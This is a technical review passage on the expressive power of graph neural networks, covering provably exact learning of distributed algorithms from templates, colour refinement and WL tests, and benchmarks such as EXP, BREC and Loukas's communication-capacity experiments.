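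Because messages are added, two neighbours of the same node must not share a slot. If no degree exceeds $D$, a node has at most $D^2$ other nodes within two steps, so $D^2+1$ local IDs, each with its own slot, are enough to give all nodes within two steps of each other different slots. These IDs have to be part of the input, and they break less symmetry than global ones. For example, the six-node cycle can be numbered 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and each of the two triangles 1, 2, 3, and colour refinement still can't distinguish the cycle from the pair of triangles.

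### Why the rounded output is exactly right

Before the network sees a state, a fixed encoding replaces it with a list of the templates that apply. In the second iteration, A and C apply at the first node, so its encoded state is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, where dividing by $\sqrt2$ scales the vector to length 1. Each training example is the encoding of a single template, such as $(1,0,0)$ for A, and its label is that template's output. With three templates, there are three training examples, and none of them combines A and C.

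The learner is a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms. If it is infinitely wide, its tangent kernel stays fixed during training. Its output after training still depends on the random initial weights, but the average over these weights has an exact formula. Since the codes of the templates are at right angles to one another, the formula is simple:

$$\mu=w_1\sum_{T\text{ applies}}y_T\;+\;w_0\sum_{T\text{ does not apply}}y_T,\qquad w_1>0\ge w_0,$$

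where $y_T$ is the output of template $T$. For the state in which A and C apply, $w_1$ is about 0.557 and $w_0$ about −0.018:

| | ID, first bit | ID, second bit | Bit | Result | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average output $\mu$ | 0.557 | −0.018 | 0.539 | 0.557 | 0.557 | −0.018 |

Setting positive numbers to 1 and all others to 0 gives the correct state. The node's own bit has a slightly lower value because template B, which does not apply, also writes a 1 there.

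In general, a bit that should be 0 receives contributions only from templates that do not apply, so its average is never positive. A bit that should be 1 receives $w_1$ at least once. Its average is positive as long as fewer than $w_1/|w_0|$ of the templates that do not apply write to the same bit. If too many do, one can add dummy training examples that never apply and have all-zero labels, which raises this limit. (The printed theorem swaps the two cases, and the printed definition of the rounding step turns 0 into 1. The proof and the experiments use the version given here.)

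A single trained network deviates from the average, so Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train $K$ networks from different random starts and average their outputs. The deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. Once it is smaller than the distance between $\mu$ and 0, it cannot change the sign, and rounding removes it completely. Back de Luca and colleagues show that for a given input, every bit is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

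$$K\ \ge\ 8\,\max\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,\ln\frac{2k'}{\delta},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one network's output and $k'$ is the length of the encoded input.

One iteration of the graph network is then

$$F(X)=F_{\text{node}}(X)\,P_C+A\,F_{\text{node}}(X)\,P_M.$$

$F_{\text{node}}$ encodes each node's state, applies the averaged networks and rounds the result. The mask $P_C$ keeps only the computation part, and $P_M$ keeps only the message part. Multiplying by the adjacency matrix $A$, which here also connects each node to itself, adds up the messages.

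### Any LOCAL algorithm with bounded memory

In the LOCAL model, a node can perform any computation between two rounds of messages. Three or four templates cannot do that in one iteration, so Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues store a Turing machine's tape in each node's state. The templates specify what the machine writes in each cell and where it moves, and each iteration carries out one step.

The theorem covers every LOCAL algorithm that runs for $L$ rounds on graphs of maximum degree $D$, provided that each node's state, messages and working memory have fixed size limits. For every such algorithm, there is a training set from which an ensemble of infinitely wide networks learns to execute the algorithm exactly. The probability of this, over the random initial weights, can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by using a large enough ensemble. If the machine takes $\tau$ steps per round, the run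 takes $(\tau+4)L$ iterations, because each round needs four more iterations to copy data to and from the tape and pass on the messages.

Let $s$ and $p$ be the numbers of tape cells for a state and a message, $m$ the length of the tape, $c$ the number of bits per symbol and $r$ the number of rules of the machine. The number of templates is

$$n_T=c\,\big(2s+(3D^2+4)\,p+m\big)+m(r-1),$$

and on a graph with $n$ nodes the required ensemble size grows like $r\,n_T^2+r\,n_T\log(n\tau L)$. For a small machine with $c=2$, $r=20$, $s=p=10$ and $m=200$, on graphs of maximum degree 3, $n_T$ is 4,860. The first term of the ensemble size is then about 470 million networks, ignoring constant factors.

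The logarithmic term, which appears to limit the size of the graph, is unnecessary. The first term already accounts for every state a node can be in, and the networks do not change between iterations. An ensemble that rounds correctly in all of those states therefore stays correct for any number of nodes and iterations.

### Message flooding and Bellman–Ford

The general construction is wasteful, so Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues also wrote templates directly for four algorithms, including breadth-first and depth-first search. The simplest is message flooding, in which one node sends a message to its neighbours and every node that receives it passes it on. In the table, $l$ is the number of bits in a message or stored number, and $d$ is the diameter of the graph.

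| | Message flooding | Bellman–Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | degree at most $D$, any number of nodes | connected, degree at most $D$, at most $2^l-1$ nodes, no negative weights, no simple path longer than $2^l-1$ |
| Templates | $4l(D^2+1)+l$ | $44D^2l+33Dl+100l+5D^2+2D+18$ |
| Iterations needed, at most | $(d+1)(D^2+4)$ | $n(n-1)\big[(d-1)(2l+D^2+6)+D^2+Dl+D+7l+16\big]$ |
| Ensemble size, up to a constant | $l^2D^4+lD^2\log(nD^2d)$ | $l^2D^4+lD^2\log\big(n^3(lD+ld+D^2d)\big)$ |

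The Bellman–Ford implementation gives each node a global ID of $l$ bits, so $l$ limits the number of nodes. Flooding needs no global IDs. A feed-forward network would need at least as many input bits as the graph has nodes, whereas the length of a state here grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, or not at all.

Most iterations of flooding serve to keep multiple templates from writing to the same bit. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues pass each incoming message along a chain of helper bits, one per slot, which takes up to $D^2+1$ iterations. A more obvious design has one template per slot that copies the message straight into the node's memory. In a test on star graphs, where the centre has many neighbours, that design failed on graphs of nine or more nodes because the templates that did not apply outweighed the one that did.

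Bellman–Ford becomes very slow. With $l=8$, $D=3$ and a graph of 255 nodes and diameter 10, there are 4,829 templates and the bound on the number of iterations is about 25 million, whereas the usual parallel version needs at most 254 steps. The templates process numbers bit by bit and update one node at a time, with messages travelling across the graph between updates.

### What the experiments tested

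Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues had the resources to train networks for message flooding only. They also calculated that the theory requires thousands of networks for this algorithm, even with $l$ and $D$ below 10.

On trees with seven nodes, the accuracy of the trained ensembles rose to 100% as they grew, and they reached it with far fewer networks than calculated. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the calculation, which adds up the failure probabilities of all iterations as if failures never overlapped. Longer messages and higher degrees needed larger ensembles, as predicted. The test is small, because there are only 11 different trees with seven nodes, and the experiments on message length used a maximum degree of 2, which allows only one tree, the path. A further test used random graphs with 5 to 20 nodes, degrees up to 3 and one-bit messages, and the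 required ensemble again grew with the degree.

The templates for all four algorithms were checked on 100 random graphs with two to seven nodes, and every output was correct. The checks used the formula for $\mu$ instead of trained networks, so they are evidence that the templates are right, but not that an ensemble of practical size could learn them.

A test of the design also used the formula in place of the networks. In complete graphs with 3 to 15 nodes, every node but one held a three-bit message, which the remaining node had to receive. The full design was correct at every size. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew when the design lacked the encoding, lacked rounding, or rounded only after adding up the messages. Rounding probably has to come first because small errors add up. With the numbers from the AND example, 31 neighbours that each contribute −0.018 to a slot would cancel a 1 that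 arrives as 0.557.

### What the network has left to learn

The training set for Bellman–Ford is the algorithm itself, written out as thousands of labelled instructions. People wrote the templates for these instructions, chose the blocks, masks and rounding, and supplied the local IDs, so training does not discover an unknown algorithm from inputs and outputs.

The encoding already determines which templates apply, so the network only has to look up their outputs and combine them. A linear layer fitted to the same training examples would store each template's output as one column of weights. For a new state, it would return the sum of the outputs that apply, divided by the square root of their number. The result is 0 for every bit that should be 0 and positive for every bit that should be 1, so a single linear layer with a small positive threshold would be exact. The large ensembles are needed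 only because the method uses wide ReLU networks, which this task does not require.

This also explains why the theorem does not conflict with the hardness of learning parities. A node can compute a parity with a short list of templates, and each training label gives the learner one template separately. In the hard problem, the learner sees only the final answer, which depends on all the instructions together.

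Within these limits, the guarantee is strong because it establishes exactness in the sense of György and colleagues. The design also makes verification easier. For flooding with $l=1$ and $D=2$, the 21 templates can combine into about 500,000 encoded states, and a computer can test a trained ensemble on all of them. An ensemble that passes every test is correct on every graph of maximum degree 2.

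In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova train networks on the intermediate steps of an algorithm and force each step into one of finitely many predefined states. They report that the networks follow the algorithm perfectly, even when the distribution of inputs changes. This supports using this kind of rounding without the hand-written templates.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) also hides the algorithm's internal states. Its networks move over a grid of symbols and learn from traces that record only what an expert program reads, what it writes and where it moves. After training on 25 traces of adding binary numbers with at most three digits, the networks added numbers with 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite-state machines from the trained networks and proved that these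 machines carry out the target algorithms exactly. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires further assumptions, which the paper supports with experiments. Unlike the Waterloo theorems, these proofs concern particular trained networks and do not guarantee that the next training run will succeed.

Papazov and colleagues chose traces because Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even with unlimited examples. His theorem does not rule out learning a smaller class this way, such as the algorithms that a short list of templates can express. Back de Luca and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the instructions can be inferred from partial traces of inputs and outputs, which would be a step in that direction.

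## What trained networks do with the expressive power they have

Proofs about training cover only special cases, so for most architectures one has to train networks and measure the results. A low score can have several causes. A network that fits its training graphs but errs on new ones has failed to generalise, as wide networks did on ENZYMES. If it doesn't fit the training graphs either, there may be no weights that fit them, or training may have failed to find them. Training error alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, so one needs other evidence about whether suitable weights exist. For shortest paths without a marked source, a theorem rules them out. For parities of degree counts, one can write suitable weights down, which suggests that training failed to find them.

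### Random features on pairs that colour refinement cannot separate

Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, proved the universality theorem for random features and tested whether training can exploit it. Their dataset EXP contains 600 pairs of graphs. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and its label is whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for the variables makes it true. In every pair, one formula is satisfiable and the other is not. Colour refinement cannot separate the two graphs, but 3-WL can.

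| Network | Enough power for EXP? | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | no | 50 |
| With random node features | yes | 96.6 to 98.0 |
| States for all triples of nodes | yes | 99.7 |
| States for connected triples only | no | 50 |
| PPGN (multiplies matrices of states) | yes | 50 |

The last two networks have the same score for different reasons. The graphs in a pair differ in triples that are not connected, so the network on connected triples never receives the difference. PPGN matches 3-WL with one state per pair of nodes, so weights that distinguish the graphs should exist. Abboud and colleagues suspect that it had too few examples. A failure to fit the examples it had is more likely, because tuning improved neither its training nor its test accuracy, and a shortage of examples would not normally prevent a network from fitting them.

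Random features made training slower and less reliable. The networks with random features needed more than 100 passes through the training data, compared with about 10 for the network on triples. They were also sensitive to the learning rate, the nonlinearity and the distribution of the random numbers. But they need far less memory. With 64 numbers per state, a 50-node graph takes 3,200 numbers, compared with 1,254,400 for the network on triples.

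The high test accuracy is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. Wang and Zhang (2023) point out in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* that the 1,200 graphs in EXP contain only six different cores, and the rest of each graph is filler. A network can therefore do well by recognising six cores that were in its training data. The graphs also have at most 73 nodes, and the 2026 theorem by Nerem and colleagues shows that for a broad class of networks with random features, no single network keeps this power on graphs of every size.

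In a second dataset, Abboud and colleagues added a few edges to the satisfiable graph in half of the pairs, which lets colour refinement separate those pairs. A network with only random features stayed below 60% accuracy on the changed pairs and reached 91% on the others. The random numbers had replaced the node types, which matter for the changed pairs. When half of the features were random and the other half recorded the node type, the network classified both kinds of pair perfectly.

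The plain network learned the changed pairs less well than the partly random networks did, although it is expressive enough to distinguish them. Abboud and colleagues think that the pairs it cannot fit interfered with its training on the pairs it can. They report only test accuracies for this dataset, which do not show whether the network failed to fit the changed pairs or to generalise from them.

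### Training a separate network for every pair

Wang and Zhang built a harder test, BREC, from 400 pairs of graphs with 10 to 198 nodes. Colour refinement separates none of the pairs, and some defeat even 4-WL. For each pair they train a new network $f$ to make its two output vectors point in different directions, with the loss

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{f(G)\cdot f(H)}{\|f(G)\|\,\|f(H)\|}\Big).$$

They then have to decide whether the outputs really differ or only reflect rounding errors. With a fixed threshold of 0.0001, PPGN appeared to separate 392 of the 400 pairs, but it also "separated" 189 graphs from renumbered copies of themselves. Wang and Zhang therefore renumber both graphs $q$ times, record the differences $d_i=f(G_i)-f(H_i)$ and compute

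$$T^2=q\,\bar d^{\top}S^{-1}\bar d,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $S$ measures how much the differences vary. A pair counts as separated only if $T^2$ exceeds a threshold for the two graphs and stays below it when they compare a graph with its own copies.

Each of the 16 networks in the study separated between 79 and 281 pairs. The table compares six of them with the exact 3-WL procedure. In the regular graphs, all nodes have the same degree. The extension graphs lie between colour refinement and 3-WL in difficulty, and the CFI graphs come from a construction that can produce pairs $k$-WL fails to separate, for any chosen $k$.

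| | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total | Total with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL, exact | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 | |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 | 212 |
| δ-k-LGNN (pairs of nodes, local) | 60 | 50 | 100 | 6 | 216 | 58 |
| I²-GNN (subgraphs) | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 | 267 |
| GSN (pattern counts) | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 | 254 |
| DropGNN (random node removal) | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 | 8 |
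| Graphormer (transformer) | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 | 79 |

PPGN separates all the basic pairs, which Wang and Zhang consider about as hard as EXP. This supports the view that PPGN's failure on EXP was not due to a lack of expressive power. On the CFI graphs, it separates 37 fewer pairs than 3-WL. PPGN may have had too few layers for such large graphs, training may have missed the right weights, or the differences may have been too small to distinguish from rounding error. BREC results cannot show which explanation is right. A failure on BREC is evidence of limited expressive power only where a theorem sets a limit, as with the 90 regular pairs that both PPGN and 3-WL miss.

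BREC also does not measure generalisation, because Wang and Zhang test each network on the pair they trained it on. With random weights, 11 of the 16 networks separated at least 90% as many pairs as they did after training. GSN, which received counts of small patterns as extra input, scored the same with and without training. Training mattered a great deal for a few others, such as DropGNN, though part of the effect of training may be to enlarge small differences until the statistical test can detect them.

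Added counts can also help a network that is already powerful. *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives PPGN the number of ways to map each connected pattern of at most five nodes into the graph so that every edge maps to an edge. PPGN separated more than twice as many regular pairs with these counts as without them. Some of the patterns contain four mutually adjacent nodes, and PPGN cannot count those patterns on its own.

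Researchers still use BREC. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) computes a numerical description of each graph and counts a pair as separated if any entry differs by more than 0.000001 between the two descriptions. It also checks that each description stays the same under three random renumberings of the graph's nodes, which guards against the false separations that Wang and Zhang found.

### Counting patterns, or something that goes with them

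Another way to measure a trained network's power is to have it count triangles or other small patterns. Wang and Zhang warn that such tests often use ordinary datasets, where a network can score well by using another property that correlates with the count.

In random graphs, for example, the number of edges is a good predictor of the number of triangles. With 20 nodes and edge probability 0.2, a graph has on average 38 edges and about 9 triangles. With edge probability 0.5, the averages are 95 edges and about 143 triangles. If a dataset mixes the two kinds, a network that only counts edges can predict the number of triangles quite well.

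In the cycle-counting experiment by Maskey and colleagues, all seven architectures fitted the training graphs almost perfectly, so the weaker ones failed to generalise. Their close fit does not show that they can represent the target, however. Plain message passing cannot count triangles on all graphs, but colour refinement separates almost all random graphs, so a plain network can memorise their labels. Its test accuracy of 84.9% may come partly from a correlation between the labels, which depend on cycles in a cycle basis, and the size of that basis. In a connected graph the size is always $|E|-|V|+1$, which a plain network can compute.

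A cleaner test would compare graphs that differ in the pattern but that colour refinement cannot tell apart. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* proves that for every number of nodes from six upwards, there are two regular graphs of that size that colour refinement cannot distinguish alone but can with a single added pattern. If a plain network scores above chance on a balanced set of such pairs, the test must be flawed.

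### Communication capacity

The evidence that limits on power do affect trained networks comes mainly from tasks designed to need a lot of it. Loukas (2020), in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, studied how much information can pass between two parts of a graph while a network runs. Suppose that $c$ edges join the two parts and that layer $t$ has width $w_t$, messages of length $p_t$ and a shared global state of length $g_t$. With $L$ layers, this communication capacity is at most

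$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(c\,\min(p_t,w_t)+g_t\big).$$

Loukas proved that to identify its input graph, up to renumbering of the nodes, a network's capacity must grow at least in proportion to $n^2$ for connected graphs with $n$ nodes and to $n$ for trees. These bounds hold on average as well as in the worst case, unlike Loukas's earlier bounds on depth and width.

Loukas built each graph by joining two connected graphs or two trees of equal size with a single edge. The label was the resulting graph's isomorphism class, and the nodes had identifiers that Loukas reshuffled within each half from graph to graph. Loukas trained 420 networks, one for each of 35 combinations of depth and width on each of 12 such tasks. With one connecting edge and no global state, a network's capacity is its depth times its width.

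| Nodes | Isomorphism classes | Bits needed to name a class | Capacity that reached 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 8 | 21 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 231 | 7.9 | 24 |
| 12 | 6,328 | 12.6 | 112 |

Capacity predicted success better than depth or width alone, as long as a network had enough layers to span the graph. The number of weights does not obviously explain this, since eight layers of width 8 have the same capacity as four layers of width 16 but only about half as many weights. But as graphs grew from 6 to 12 nodes, the required capacity rose 28-fold, much faster than the fourfold growth in $n^2$ that the theory requires.

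Networks below the theoretical bound did poorly even on the training graphs, so poor generalisation alone cannot explain their results. Loukas concludes that they lacked the expressive power for the task. The theorem does not justify this conclusion, for two reasons. First, the plotted bounds count each number in the network as a single bit, but a 32-bit number has more than enough bits to identify any of the 6,328 classes. Bravo and colleagues showed in 2024 how much information one number per node can carry if it is precise enough. Second, the theorem assumes that the nodes reach a majority or a consensus on the answer, whereas the trained networks added up all final node states. A sum can combine information from the two halves of the graph even if none of it has crossed the connecting edge. The experiment therefore shows that small networks failed to fit the training data, but it does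 not rule out that some weights would have worked.

A larger network with ten layers of width 32 fitted practically every training graph in all 12 tasks. Its test accuracy was at least 99.96% on all tasks except the two with the largest trees, where it was 97.4% (20 nodes) and 82.9% (22 nodes). The network failed to generalise fully on those two tasks, and Loukas expects more training data to reduce the errors. The perfect score on six-node graphs means little, because that task has at most 144 different numbered graphs and the dataset has 10,000 examples, so nearly every test graph also occurs in training.

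### What extra power could add on common benchmarks

On ordinary benchmarks, colour refinement leaves much less room for improvement. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) examined 11 collections of graphs. In eight, a single round separates all non-isomorphic graphs. MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules, is the only one where one round leaves many graphs unseparated, and three rounds identify 96% of those.

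Zopf then computed the highest accuracy that any rule based on the colours after one round could reach, and measured how well trained one-layer networks fit the data. The table gives the results for six collections as percentages. "Colour counts" is a feed-forward network that receives the number of nodes of each colour. The last three columns show results for the Graph Isomorphism Network, the Graph Convolutional Network and the graph attention network (GAT), which averages the neighbours' states with learned weights.

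| Dataset | Ceiling | Colour counts | Isomorphism | Convolutional | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 90.7 | 84.8 |
| PROTEINS | 99.7 | 99.7 | 92.6 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| NCI109 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 88.1 | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| IMDB-B | 88.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| REDDIT-B | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 51.0 |
| REDDIT-M-5K | 100 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 21.1 |

This design measures fit and not generalisation, and the ceiling helps explain some of the failures. On REDDIT-M-5K, any two different graphs have different colour counts, so the feed-forward network had all the information it needed. It still reached only 59.7%, so either it was too small or training stopped short of a good fit.

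Attention probably failed on the last three collections for a different reason. Their nodes have no features, so averaging over neighbours yields no information, as with the mean in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The scores of 51.0% and 21.1% are close to chance for two and five classes. The convolutional network avoids this problem because its weights depend on the nodes' degrees. Zopf discusses the table in terms of how easily the networks train, but the attention results look like a limit on what the network can represent.

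Zopf concludes that limited expressive power does not hold back message-passing networks in practice. Later work supports this for these benchmarks. Subramonian and colleagues found in 2023 that on all nine of their benchmarks, a perfect isomorphism test would have the same accuracy ceiling as three rounds of colour refinement. Maskey and colleagues noted in 2025 that more expressive networks often score higher on such data even when they separate no additional graphs. In those cases, their advantage must come from something else, such as features that make the right rule easier to learn.

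Subramonian and colleagues also report that the groups formed by colour refinement share almost no information with the labels after correction for chance. This is weak evidence about whether a graph's structure predicts its label, because the corrected score is close to 0 for any labels when nearly every graph is alone in its group.

In another experiment, they measured how similar a trained Graph Isomorphism Network's outputs were for pairs of graphs, and compared this with the similarity of the graphs' colour counts. On all but one of the graph benchmarks, the network's similarities corresponded more closely to whether two graphs had the same label. Training had thus moved the network's outputs away from the colours and towards the labels. This is expected on graphs whose labels were used in training, so the result is evidence of fit more than of generalisation.

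### Whether networks need the graph at all

A network can score well on a benchmark without using the edges much, so a high score need not depend on fine distinctions of structure. Zopf calculated that a classifier given only the number of atoms of each element in a molecule can reach up to 91.3% accuracy on NCI1, a collection of 4,110 molecules. On REDDIT-B, a classifier given only the number of nodes can reach up to 83.9%. These figures are upper limits for a lookup table built using every graph's label, so a network would do worse on new graphs.

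Direct comparisons also suggest that more expressive power does not guarantee better performance. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2023) report in *The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* that simple feed-forward networks with some added graph information beat more expressive graph neural networks on several node-classification problems. Maskey and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues in which models that do not use the graph at all outperform sophisticated graph neural networks on certain tasks.

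When a graph network scores lower than a model that ignores the edges, lack of expressive power cannot explain the result if the graph network is otherwise at least as large, because it could ignore the edges too. Telling whether it failed to fit the training data or failed to generalise requires its training accuracy, which a comparison of test scores leaves out.

Even when the edges do help, the learned weights may not deserve the credit. *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science* (2025) points out that message passing without any trainable weights already computes how similar two nodes are. To see why, give every node its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere. After one round of summing, the state $m_v$ has a 1 for each neighbour of $v$, so

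$$m_u\cdot m_v=|N(u)\cap N(v)|,$$

the number of neighbours that $u$ and $v$ have in common. Random feature vectors of length 1 give approximately the same result if they are long enough to be nearly at right angles. People with many common friends are likely to know each other, so an untrained network can predict friendships fairly well. To find out what training added, one would have to compare the trained network with the same network before training, and to find out what the graph added, with one trained without the edges.
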